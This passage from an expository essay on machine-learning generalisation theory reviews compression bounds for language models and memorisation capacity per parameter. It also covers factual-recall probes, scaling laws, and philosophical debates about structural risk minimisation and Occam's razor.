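Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduced the penalty by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. Let c be the file size in nats divided by the number of training tokens. The main term in their bound is c ln V, while the earlier token bound grows with √c. They studied models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation. At 3 bits per parameter, they estimated c at about 1/9. With V = 50,000, the main term is about 1.2 nats per token, compared with about 2.6 from the square-root formula. Smoothing, rounding the weights and the variation in the loss raise the total gap to about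 1.8 nats. Adding the training loss of around 2 nats gives a bound of about 4, compared with 11 for guessing.

They evaluated the bound on Pythia models stored at 4 bits per parameter, and it was tighter for larger models. (They left out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding damaged it too much.) The bound's main term doesn't shrink with size, because tokens per parameter and bits per parameter are both fixed. The bound improves because the training loss, the variation in the loss and the damage from rounding all fall as the models get larger.

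A second calculation suggests that c itself could fall. It measures the information in the model with a prequential code, by adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss. This total grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. The prequential code gave worse bounds than rounding for every Pythia model, and should give better ones only once models reach 20 to 30 billion parameters. The calculation also uses an estimate of the data's shortest description where a proof needs a lower bound, so it is weaker evidence than the bounds from actual files.

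### Do complexity measures rank trained networks correctly?

A loose bound could still be useful if its penalty were higher for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for about 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the gap between training and test error did.

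A measure that tracks network depth but is otherwise random would still have a rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap. The study therefore also compared networks that differ in only one setting, which reduces that measure's correlation to 0.11. Many measures based on the size of the weights ranked networks in the wrong order. The best were PAC-Bayes measures and others based on sharpness, which is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change.

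A measure can score well on average and still fail completely in some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures in many separate experimental conditions, and each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one condition.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can also change a measure greatly. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route through the network. Switching from one common optimiser to another at the same learning rate cut the path norm on small training sets from about 100,000 to about 0.1. Lowering the new optimiser's learning rate brought it back above 100,000, and test error barely changed throughout. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but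 it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits and clothing as for CIFAR-10, which is much harder.

The parameter count p passes Zhang and Louis's stability test almost perfectly because changing the optimiser doesn't affect it, so stability alone doesn't make a measure useful. A PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights fit all the training labels did track the difficulty of the data. Zhang and Louis approximate this probability with a model of infinitely wide networks, which leaves out the optimiser and can't represent the learning of new features. They acknowledge that these omissions may partly explain the bound's stability.

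### Do the bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson argues that compressed size can bound the error of a large neural network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had found a precise measure by which very large networks are simple, and Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure. The bounds don't use the parameter count, and they give no useful guarantee for networks trained on random labels, as they should.

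Compression bounds don't explain why training finds networks that compress. Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument shows that the complexity is low but not why, and Wilson calls the stronger compression of larger models a "fascinating open question". Zhang and Louis argue that even a tight bound may reveal little about the original network. In the compression bounds they examined, the compressed network's training error was large, grew with the sample size and made up much of the total. The divergence hardly changed with sample size on either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They conclude that such a bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme. The bound remains valid, but this is a fair objection to using it as an explanation.

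The tightness of such bounds may also be limited. Zhang and Louis cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) as showing that no bound is uniformly tight when networks have far more parameters than the data can determine. The same training set and network can occur under two distributions, with low risk under one and high risk under the other, and a bound computed from only the training set and network has to allow for both.

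Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a deeper objection in 2019, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. (Kolter is also one of the researchers behind the 2025 language-model bound.) A simplified version of their example uses a linear classifier. Each input is x = yu + z, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector and z is noise in so many dimensions that different noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. Training adds up the examples multiplied by their labels, which gives

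w = nu + Σ y_i z_i.

The classifier predicts the sign of w·x. We choose the scale so that n‖u‖² = 1 and ‖z‖² is about 2. On a new example, y(w·x) is about 1, so the prediction is right.

If we reverse every noise vector in the training set, the new set is as probable as the original, and training on it gives another classifier, w′, that also predicts new examples well. But on the original examples y_i(w′·x_i) is about 1 − 2 = −1, so w′ gets all of them wrong. Its training error on the original sample is 1, although its risk is close to 0. Any upper bound on the largest gap between training error and risk must therefore be close to 1, even if it accounts for effective capacity by covering only the classifiers that training typically produces.

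The countable-hypothesis bound has the same problem if we apply it to w itself. Hoeffding's inequality limits gaps in both directions with almost the same penalty, so the penalty for w′ must be near 1. Training is as likely to produce w as w′, so the penalty for w will typically be near 1 too.

The reply is to bound the error of a simpler classifier that makes nearly the same predictions. In the example, dropping the noise terms leaves nu, which classifies both old and new examples correctly and doesn't depend on the noise in the sample. Jeffrey Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy developed this kind of argument in 2020. A compression bound that replaces a network with a rounded copy uses the same strategy. Extending the bound to the original network requires showing that the two predict alike on new data, and the language-model bounds don't include that step.

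Training may find compressible networks because the architecture already favours simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this idea in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. They drew a network's weights at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. Simple functions, whose lists of 128 outputs compress well, came up far more often than complicated ones.

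The researchers weakened this preference by drawing the weights from a wider distribution, without changing the architecture or the parameter count. They trained both versions to fit 64 of the strings perfectly and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker preference made many more errors when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complicated. Because the researchers changed the preference directly, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation across trained networks, though these networks are tiny compared with a language model.

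## Does parameter count predict how much a language model can store?

For language models of similar design that have trained for long enough, the amount of information a model can store about its training data is roughly proportional to its parameter count p, at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The rate varies with the data, the training and the position of the parameters in the network. Parameter count is a better guide to how many facts a model can recall than to how well it reasons.

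Storage experiments count the bits that ordinary training puts into the weights. This count differs from VC dimension, which depends on what the weights could fit in the best case. It also doesn't measure predictive ability, since a model can predict new text well without having stored any particular passage.

### Memorising random strings

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. A trained model's predictions define a code, as in MDL. The number of bits the model has memorised is the total information in the strings, at 704 bits each, minus their total length under that code. As the researchers added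 strings, the number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off. They took the highest number as the model's storage capacity.

The table shows six of their 16 networks and the average of all 16.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits per parameter, 16-bit | Bits per parameter, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,400 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 64 | 235,000 | 3.94 | 4.08 |
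| 4 | 256 | 3.70 million | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 3.65 | 3.96 |
| Average of 16 | | | 3.51 | 3.83 |

In 32-bit training, the largest network had 85 times as many parameters as the smallest and stored 80 times as many bits. The network's shape also matters, since the best 16-bit network stored 38% more bits per parameter than the worst.

These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more, and longer training does find better ones. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using a network with 2.2 million parameters. They got 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that far fewer parameters can be enough, since a transformer can memorise N facts with roughly √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic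 factors. But for a million facts, that means about a thousand parameters holding a thousand bits each, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold.

Doubling the precision raised the average by only 9%. The 16-bit format covers the same range of magnitudes as the 32-bit one, so the extra bits only add finer digits to each weight. Those digits hardly affect the network's predictions, which is probably why training stores so little in them. In the one-parameter sine class, by contrast, the finer digits determine the labels.

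Tan and colleagues also show that equal numbers of trained parameters can store different amounts. They trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights added to a frozen network. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters stored 2.03 bits per parameter when added to the attention layers, which combine information across positions, and 3.06 when added to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In another test, a larger adapter on an untrained network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to rescale the outputs raised this to 3.23 bits per parameter, an increase of about half a million bits in total.

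With real text, a model can also lower its loss by learning general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of individual passages rose until the data exceeded the model's storage capacity, then declined. Test loss showed double descent at about the same point. Modern models are trained on far more data than they can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. The training text for one such model takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much, and text cannot be compressed that far.

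They also tested whether capacity stays proportional to p in larger models. They used the ratio of capacity to data size to predict how reliably an observer could tell whether a passage was in the training data. On models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, four of the six predicted scores were within three points of the measured ones, and the other two were off by four and nine points. The prediction formula has a free multiplier on capacity, so the results support proportionality but give little evidence about the value 3.6.

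### Storing facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models store when trained on facts instead of random strings. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and described them in short biographies with varied wording. One person's attributes carry about 48 bits. Sufficiently trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. At that rate, 100 million parameters can store the attributes of roughly four million people.

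The 2-bit and 3.6-bit figures don't conflict, because they come from different data and training. A model trained on the biographies must also learn how sentences express the facts, and the count doesn't include that.

Storing 2 bits per parameter requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the rate falls to 1 bit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of irrelevant text for every useful one, the amount stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special marker reduced the loss to a factor of two. A fixed number of bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much a model could store, but not of how much of a given fact collection it has stored.

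Precision affects storage more once it gets low. Rounding trained weights to 8 bits did no measurable harm, while rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained networks at low precision from the start, with most weights limited to three values. At 25 million parameters, these networks ended up with 9% of the facts that a 16-bit network of the same size stored, though their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was only 1.58 times as high.

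The networks with three-valued weights stored many more facts early in training, then lost most of them when the learning rate stayed too long in a certain range. A different learning-rate schedule increased the final number of stored facts by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million. The three-valued weights were therefore not the main obstacle, and storage can change severalfold while parameter count, precision and data stay the same.

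### The smallest transformer that memorises N facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, turned the question round and searched for the smallest network that memorises a given set of facts perfectly. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, as in "Paris, capital of, France". With N facts there were N/3 entities and three relations, and the objects were random. For one-layer transformers, the smallest sufficient width w rose from 3.3 at N = 45 to 19 at N = 49,920 (averages over three runs). It followed

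w = 2.76 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1,

and a statistical test rejected a power law.

Logarithmic growth in w appears far better than a constant number of bits per parameter only if the count excludes the embedding table. The attention and feed-forward layers have 12w² + 15w parameters, which grows like (ln N)², but the table adds w numbers for each of the N entities. At N = 49,920, the table contains 99% of all the parameters. The remaining 4,617 would need to hold about 152 bits each to store the facts without it.

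Once the table is included, logarithmic growth is what a constant rate predicts. Each entity adds w numbers to the table and is the subject of three facts, each worth log₂(N/3) bits. If nearly all the parameters are in the table and each stores c bits, then

w ≈ 3 log₂(N/3)/c.

For N = 49,920 and c = 2.2, this gives w = 19, the measured value. Basareh and colleagues' totals range from 0.72 to 1.80 bits per parameter for N up to 780, and from 2.04 to 2.19 for every larger N. Their data fit a rate that levels off as N grows, which is closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's finding than the study's headline result suggests.

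A second experiment makes it less likely that the agreement is an accident of the growing table. It held N at 9,216 and changed the mix of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the smallest width was 6. With 96 entities and 96 relations, it was 45, and the table held only about a quarter of the parameters. The widths differ more than sevenfold, but the rates were 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter.

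Design and tuning still affect how many bits each parameter stores. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as N^0.75, so the bits stored per parameter would fall as N grows. A newer architecture, OLMo-3, memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the original design needed a width of 14.3. OLMo-3 therefore stored about 2.7 bits per parameter if it has separate tables for input and output, or 5.3 if it shares one table as the original does.

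### Factual recall in released models

Researchers can't control how commercial models are trained, but they can test them with questions. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, about details such as the founding year of a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Reasoning helps little with such questions. Li compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with their parameter counts, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion.

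The score rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in p, with an R² of 0.91. Storage grows in proportion to p, but the extra facts a larger model stores are rarer, so the score grows only with log p.

The R² of 0.91 overstates how precisely the score predicts a model's size, because the sizes differ by a factor of 12,000. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a model estimated at 100 billion parameters could plausibly have anywhere from 31 billion to 320 billion.

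Mixture-of-experts models help to separate storage from computation because they contain many sub-networks, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. Among 41 such models, total parameter count predicted factual scores with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for the number of parameters active at once. Controlled experiments also link storage more closely to total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but their storage per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) added experts while holding the active parameters fixed, and found that memorisation kept improving while reasoning levelled off.

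Li's first version had serious errors. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The link between score and log p remained. Li has since removed 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and now gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The figures of 0.91 and 3.2 come from this revised version.

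Two confounds remain. Larger models often train on more text, which gives them more exposures to each rare fact, so part of the apparent effect of parameter count may be an effect of data. A model may also decline to answer, and the scoring can't distinguish a refusal from a missing fact. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, but on one hard tier Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

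### The densing law

On other benchmarks, newer models need fewer parameters to reach the same score. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by its actual size. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion and was released about four months earlier. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University, 2025), the published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

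Density depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's design. The calculation assumes that the reference models train on one trillion tokens, so a model that scores higher because it trained on ten trillion also gets a higher density. The reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained have at most about 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of larger models are extrapolations.

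Li tested whether factual recall follows the same trend, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, the score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the score would rise by 1.29 points a month. The table compares Li's questions with four published benchmarks, using developer-reported scores.

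| Benchmark | Models | R² with log p | R² of Li's questions, same models | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Parameter count predicts scores less well on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, and those scores rise faster at a fixed model size. Li says this falsifies the densing law. Sturb and LawrenceC found the same flat trend in every check they ran, but point out that it refutes the law only for rare facts, which the law was never meant to cover. Their reading is better, because the table shows rising scores on the kind of benchmark Xiao and colleagues used.

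### Parameters and loss

Scaling laws describe how a language model's average loss falls as it grows. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss follows a power law in parameters, data and computation. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) still uses the usual split into three terms, which we can write as

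loss = E + A/p^a + B/D^b,

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to data. If a were 1/3, a model would need eight times as many parameters to halve the second term, and the other two terms would stay the same. Parameter count therefore predicts loss only when we also know the amount of data, and the constants change with the architecture and the quality of the text.

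Some versions of the law also account for the precision of the weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) replaces p with an effective count that depends on the number of bits per weight. Its fit implies that using a fixed amount of memory for more parameters reduces loss more than using it for more bits per weight. This may not hold for storing facts. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of a 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits raised its perplexity by about 70% but removed nearly three-quarters of the passages it could reproduce word for word. Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on a rare fact, so a model can lose many such facts with little effect on its average loss.

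## Does a preference for simpler classes need the world to be simple?

Penalizing capacity can help even when the truth is complicated. The guarantees of structural risk minimization (SRM) hold for every distribution, so they don't require the best hypothesis to be simple. But they are stronger when a good hypothesis appears early in the sequence of classes, which the analyst chooses. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a general reason to prefer simpler explanations, as Occam's razor advises, or only an assumption about the subject under study.

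### An argument from prediction

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories …*, argued that Akaike's work lets data give evidence about the form of a curve. Philosophers used to treat curve fitting as a problem that data alone could not settle, because many different curves pass close to the same points. Choosing between a line and a parabola seemed to need a prior probability, a background theory or a taste for simplicity. AIC estimates how accurately each family of curves will predict once fitted. A family with fewer parameters gets a smaller penalty because it has less room to fit noise, whether or not the true curve has few parameters.

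Norton's *Simplicity in Model Selection* calls the argument "quite a revelation" for philosophers of science, because judging simplicity had seemed to require a high level of human insight and AIC does it with a mechanical rule. But the rule has a narrow scope. Sterkenburg reports a consensus that AIC can't explain, for example, why anyone should have preferred Copernicus's astronomy to Ptolemy's.

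### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober also raised a difficulty for their own argument, the subfamily problem. As in the earlier example of the degree-nine curve, an analyst can define a class containing only one curve, which fits the data perfectly. That class has no adjustable parameters, so AIC doesn't penalise it at all.

Suppose ten observations scatter around a straight line with a known noise variance of 1. The AIC score is then p plus half the sum of squared errors, apart from a constant. The table gives expected values, and its last column shows the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs.

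| Class | p | Half the squared error on the sample | AIC score | Half the squared error on fresh outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All straight lines | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| All curves of degree nine or less | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the curve that fits perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For the first two classes, the AIC score equals the error on fresh outcomes. For the third, the score is far too low because the analyst used the sample to choose the curve.

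Sterkenburg's reply on behalf of SRM is that its guarantees cover only classes fixed before the sample.

The reply blocks the trick, but it also limits what SRM can justify. An analyst who put some strange degree-nine curve first in the sequence before seeing any data would have a valid guarantee. So the theory supports trading fit against the penalties implied by a sequence fixed in advance, but not a universal preference for lines over degree-nine curves.

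The reply also lacks a justification for moving from a reliable procedure to trust in the hypothesis it has selected. Sterkenburg mentions two ways to take this step, neither of which involves simplicity. One, following Ronald Fisher, is to argue that either the risk is close to the training error or something very improbable has happened, and that it is reasonable to dismiss the second possibility. The other, following Jerzy Neyman, is to argue that someone who always acts on such bounds will go wrong in only a small fraction of cases.

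### Norton's objection

If the analyst chooses the order of the classes, a penalty may encode only a belief about which hypotheses are likely to be good. Using that belief to justify the penalty would be circular.

John Norton makes a version of this objection. He holds that facts about a domain, rather than general rules, justify inductive inferences. Sterkenburg reports that Norton identifies three such facts behind curve fitting. The analyst needs the right account of how errors arise, a way of describing curves that suits the domain, and an ordering of curve families that starts with those matching stronger or more probable processes. On this view, talk of simplicity is only a substitute for these facts.

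An example from Shalizi's *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* illustrates the objection. A sine wave belongs to no class in a sequence of polynomials of increasing degree, because the wave stays between −1 and 1 and every nonconstant polynomial is unbounded. But it can belong to the first class in a sequence built from sines and cosines. An analyst who studies tides has good reason to use the second sequence, but that reason comes from knowledge of tides.

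VC dimension doesn't give a neutral order either. The half-planes defined by the functions a + bx + cy have d = 3. The functions a + bx⁷ + cy also form a three-dimensional space, so by Dudley's theorem the classifiers they define have d = 3 too. A sequence of classes could start with the seventh-power functions and add the term x later. SRM would then penalize a sloping straight line more than a seventh-power curve, and its guarantees would be just as valid. Choosing the class weights gives the analyst still more freedom.

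### Simple and complex worlds

In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) try to calculate how much a preference for simplicity hurts model selection when the truth is complex. They consider a regression problem with two families of models, a simple one with a low VC dimension and a complex one with a higher one. In a "simple world" a member of the simple family generates the data, with a little noise added, and in a "complex world" a member of the complex family does. They ask how many examples are enough to guarantee, with a given probability, that a method selects from the right family, and they compare SRM with empirical risk minimization (ERM) over both families together.

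Suppose that training error is within ε_S of risk throughout the simple family and within ε_C throughout the complex one, with ε_S < ε_C. Let Δ be the difference in risk between the best members of the two families. ERM is sure to pick the right family if ε_S + ε_C < Δ. SRM adds ε_S and ε_C to the training errors as penalties, so it is sure to pick the right family if 2ε_S < Δ in a simple world or 2ε_C < Δ in a complex one.

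With VC dimensions of 3 and 10, Δ = 0.1 and gaps of √(d/n), ERM needs about 2,400 examples whether the world is simple or complex. SRM needs 1,200 in the simple world and 4,000 in the complex one. Both methods find the right family with enough data, but Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that in a complex world the penalty "provably slows down" learning.

That wording is too strong because, as Sterkenburg objects, these sample sizes come from worst-case upper bounds. Each is enough to guarantee success, but either method may succeed with far fewer samples. Showing that SRM is slower would also require lower bounds.

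The result also concerns finding the right family, but a method that picks the wrong family may still predict better. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, lower-order models predicted a process of order 10 better than order-10 models did when the series were short. A simple model can therefore be the right choice in a complex world when data are scarce.

The comparison also assumes that the learner knows the size of Δ, though not which family is better. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues admit that knowing this size may be unrealistic. The families also must not be nested. In a nested sequence, the larger class never has higher training error under ERM, so training error could never show that the simple class is enough.

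### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which go back to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, rule out the claim that simple hypotheses predict better in every domain. Suppose four points remain unlabeled after fitting. They have 16 possible labelings, and any prediction gets two of the four labels right on average across them. If a simple rule beats a complicated one on some labelings, it must lose by the same total on the others. In the late 1990s Pedro Domingos used such results to argue against a general preference for the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well.

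This version of the no-free-lunch theorem gives every labeling equal weight, which hardly anyone would do for a real subject. But the version in statistical learning theory needs no averaging. For any learning method and sample size, there is a distribution on which that method fails with high probability although another method would succeed. This is true even of universally consistent methods, because their risk can approach the lowest achievable value arbitrarily slowly.

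Sterkenburg, building on joint work with Grünwald, replies that the theorems apply to a method only after someone has supplied its classes. ERM on any particular class, such as half-planes, fails in some domains, but the general recipe "choose a class, then run ERM on it" still has a guarantee relative to whatever class of finite VC dimension the analyst chooses. Sterkenburg accepts Domingos's complaint that the theory still gives no help in finding a class that contains a good hypothesis, and argues that learning always starts from some beliefs, so the useful question is how to proceed from them.

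### A means-ends argument

Sterkenburg's own defence of simplicity is based on what someone has to do to get a certain kind of guarantee, not on the claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

The first version, from 2025, concerns a single class. ERM has a guarantee only if the class has finite VC dimension, and a smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee. The advice is therefore to keep the class as simple as prior knowledge allows. Prior knowledge has to set the limit because the simplest class contains only one hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn. This makes the advice nearly useless to an analyst who knows too little to commit to a small class.

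The version from 2026 is meant for that analyst. It has two premises:

- To have the SRM guarantees for a very rich set of hypotheses, one must trade fit for simplicity.
- One should aim to have those guarantees.

To get the oracle inequality and the computable bound on the selected hypothesis's risk, the analyst first divides the rich set into a sequence of classes, each with finite VC dimension. "Simplicity" here means low capacity, and neither guarantee assumes that the truth is simple.

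Sterkenburg acknowledges that the first premise is not fully proved. His theorem that ERM can't nonuniformly learn a class of infinite VC dimension rules out only one method that ignores capacity. He finds it hard to imagine another method that gets similar guarantees without trading fit for simplicity, but he leaves the case of cross-validation open because its theory is less developed. If cross-validation turned out to behave much like SRM, he would weaken the conclusion to say that we should proceed as if we were trading fit for simplicity.

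Hold-out selection is a more immediate problem for the premise, because with finitely many classes it needs no capacity penalty. The held-out error gives a computable bound on the risk of the selected hypothesis. An oracle inequality also follows, because the selected hypothesis does nearly as well as the best ĥ_k, and each ĥ_k has the usual ERM guarantee for its class. With infinitely many classes, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi's theorem adds a term in log k, which depends on a class's position in the sequence, not its capacity.

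So guarantees of this kind don't need an explicit capacity penalty. Hold-out still relies on dividing the rich set into classes of finite VC dimension, and it often doesn't select the hypothesis with the lowest training error. That fits the weaker "as if" conclusion better than the original one.

For the second premise, Sterkenburg argues that SRM offers a large gain if the analyst is lucky and a small loss otherwise. The example here uses 100 nested classes with d_k = k, equal class weights, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and a constant of 1 in the bound. For ERM on the largest class, the bound allows a gap of 0.101 between training error and risk. The table gives the gap that the SRM bound allows for four of the classes.

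| Class | Gap under SRM | Compared with ERM on the largest class |
|---|---|---|
| H_1 | 0.029 | 71% smaller |
| H_25 | 0.057 | 44% smaller |
| H_75 | 0.091 | 10% smaller |
| H_100 | 0.104 | 2% larger |

SRM has the smaller gap for the first 95 classes. An analyst can value this without believing that an early class contains a good hypothesis.

But a guarantee that is 2% weaker still doesn't help an analyst who turned to SRM because the ERM guarantee was too weak. Sterkenburg answers that the analyst can at least use the computable bound to judge the result. If SRM selects a hypothesis from an early class, the risk is probably low when the training error is low and high when the training error is high, in which case the analyst should think again. If it selects one from a late class, the bound is weak, but the selection suggests that the order of the classes suited the problem badly.

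This is a good reason to want the bound, but an analyst who designs a new sequence around the same data loses the guarantee, for the same reason as in the subfamily problem. To keep it, the analyst must either use fresh data for the second attempt or have included the new sequence from the start and given it some of the class weight.

The argument partly answers the charge of circularity. SRM's guarantees hold whether or not the early classes contain a good hypothesis, so the analyst can use it without assuming that they do. But the strength of the oracle inequality depends on where the good hypotheses fall in the sequence, and Sterkenburg concedes that to this extent an assumption about the world remains. Norton is right that choosing a good sequence depends on knowledge of the domain.

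### Is capacity a kind of simplicity?

Occam's razor usually compares individual explanations, whereas capacity is a property of a class. Shalizi uses an example to show why the class matters. Suppose a classifier with a true error rate of one in 100,000 is tested on a million independent examples. Its chance of labelling them all correctly is about 0.0045%, so if the first classifier anyone tries passes this test, we can be confident that its error rate is lower than that. But among ten million classifiers with that error rate, we would expect about 450 to pass by luck. The evidence therefore weakens as we search more alternatives, regardless of the length of the winning formula.

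Judea Pearl reached a similar conclusion in 1978, when he linked the credibility of hypotheses to the length of their descriptions. There are fewer than 2^(c+1) strings of at most c bits, so a class of hypotheses with short descriptions has to be small. But Pearl added that any other set of hypotheses of the same size would have given identical results. Daniel Herrmann later sharpened the point with an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which selects from small sets of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

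Description length also depends on the language, just as codeword lengths in two-part MDL depend on the code. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, limits this dependence, because switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two particular hypotheses. VC dimension doesn't depend on the language, so Sterkenburg calls it a robust measure of simplicity.

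Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni say that SRM balances fit against "something else". They prefer to treat VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity because the two can differ, as they do for the sine class, which has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Vapnik went further and suggested that statistical learning theory should perhaps discard Occam's razor, which he took to mean using the fewest parameters. The choice of word doesn't change the mathematics, but someone who hears that learning theory supports "simplicity" may well think of short formulas or few parameters, and the guarantees don't support a preference for either as such.

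In many practical problems, the class with simpler formulas also has lower capacity, as lines do compared with parabolas. Sterkenburg suggests that this overlap could help explain why choosing simple formulas so often works, even though it doesn't justify the habit.

### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly defends Occam's razor without using capacity or prediction error. He argues that the razor keeps an investigator on "the straightest possible path to the truth", where a straight path is one with few changes of mind.

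Suppose the truth is a polynomial and the measurements become more and more precise. A small quadratic term may go undetected for a long time, but once detected it doesn't go away. An investigator who always proposes the lowest degree that fits the data starts with a constant, and changes degree at most k times if the true degree is k. A second investigator proposes a parabola while the data still look straight. If the truth is a line, this investigator must eventually switch to a line or never reach the truth. If a small quadratic term appears after that switch, the second investigator has to switch back, and so changes degree twice where the first would change once.

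The argument doesn't assume that low degrees are more probable, so it too avoids the charge of circularity. But it gives no guarantee at any particular sample size, since the next term might appear at any time. Norton classes it as economy in searching, which he regards as a merely pragmatic reason for simplicity. The argument also relies on a natural order of complexity in which new effects can appear but never disappear.

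Kelly rejects the defence from learning theory. He objects that it concerns passive prediction, whereas people use theories to decide how to act, and their actions can change the distribution that produced the data. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the whole framework. For instance, a model that predicts illness from patients' records may stop working once doctors use its predictions to change treatments.

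Kelly also objects that the argument from overfitting depends on noise in the data, and that a link between simplicity and truth should not. The objection is only partly right, because the theory needs random sampling but not noisy labels. With a class of infinite VC dimension, learning can fail even if every label is correct, because the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of other points.
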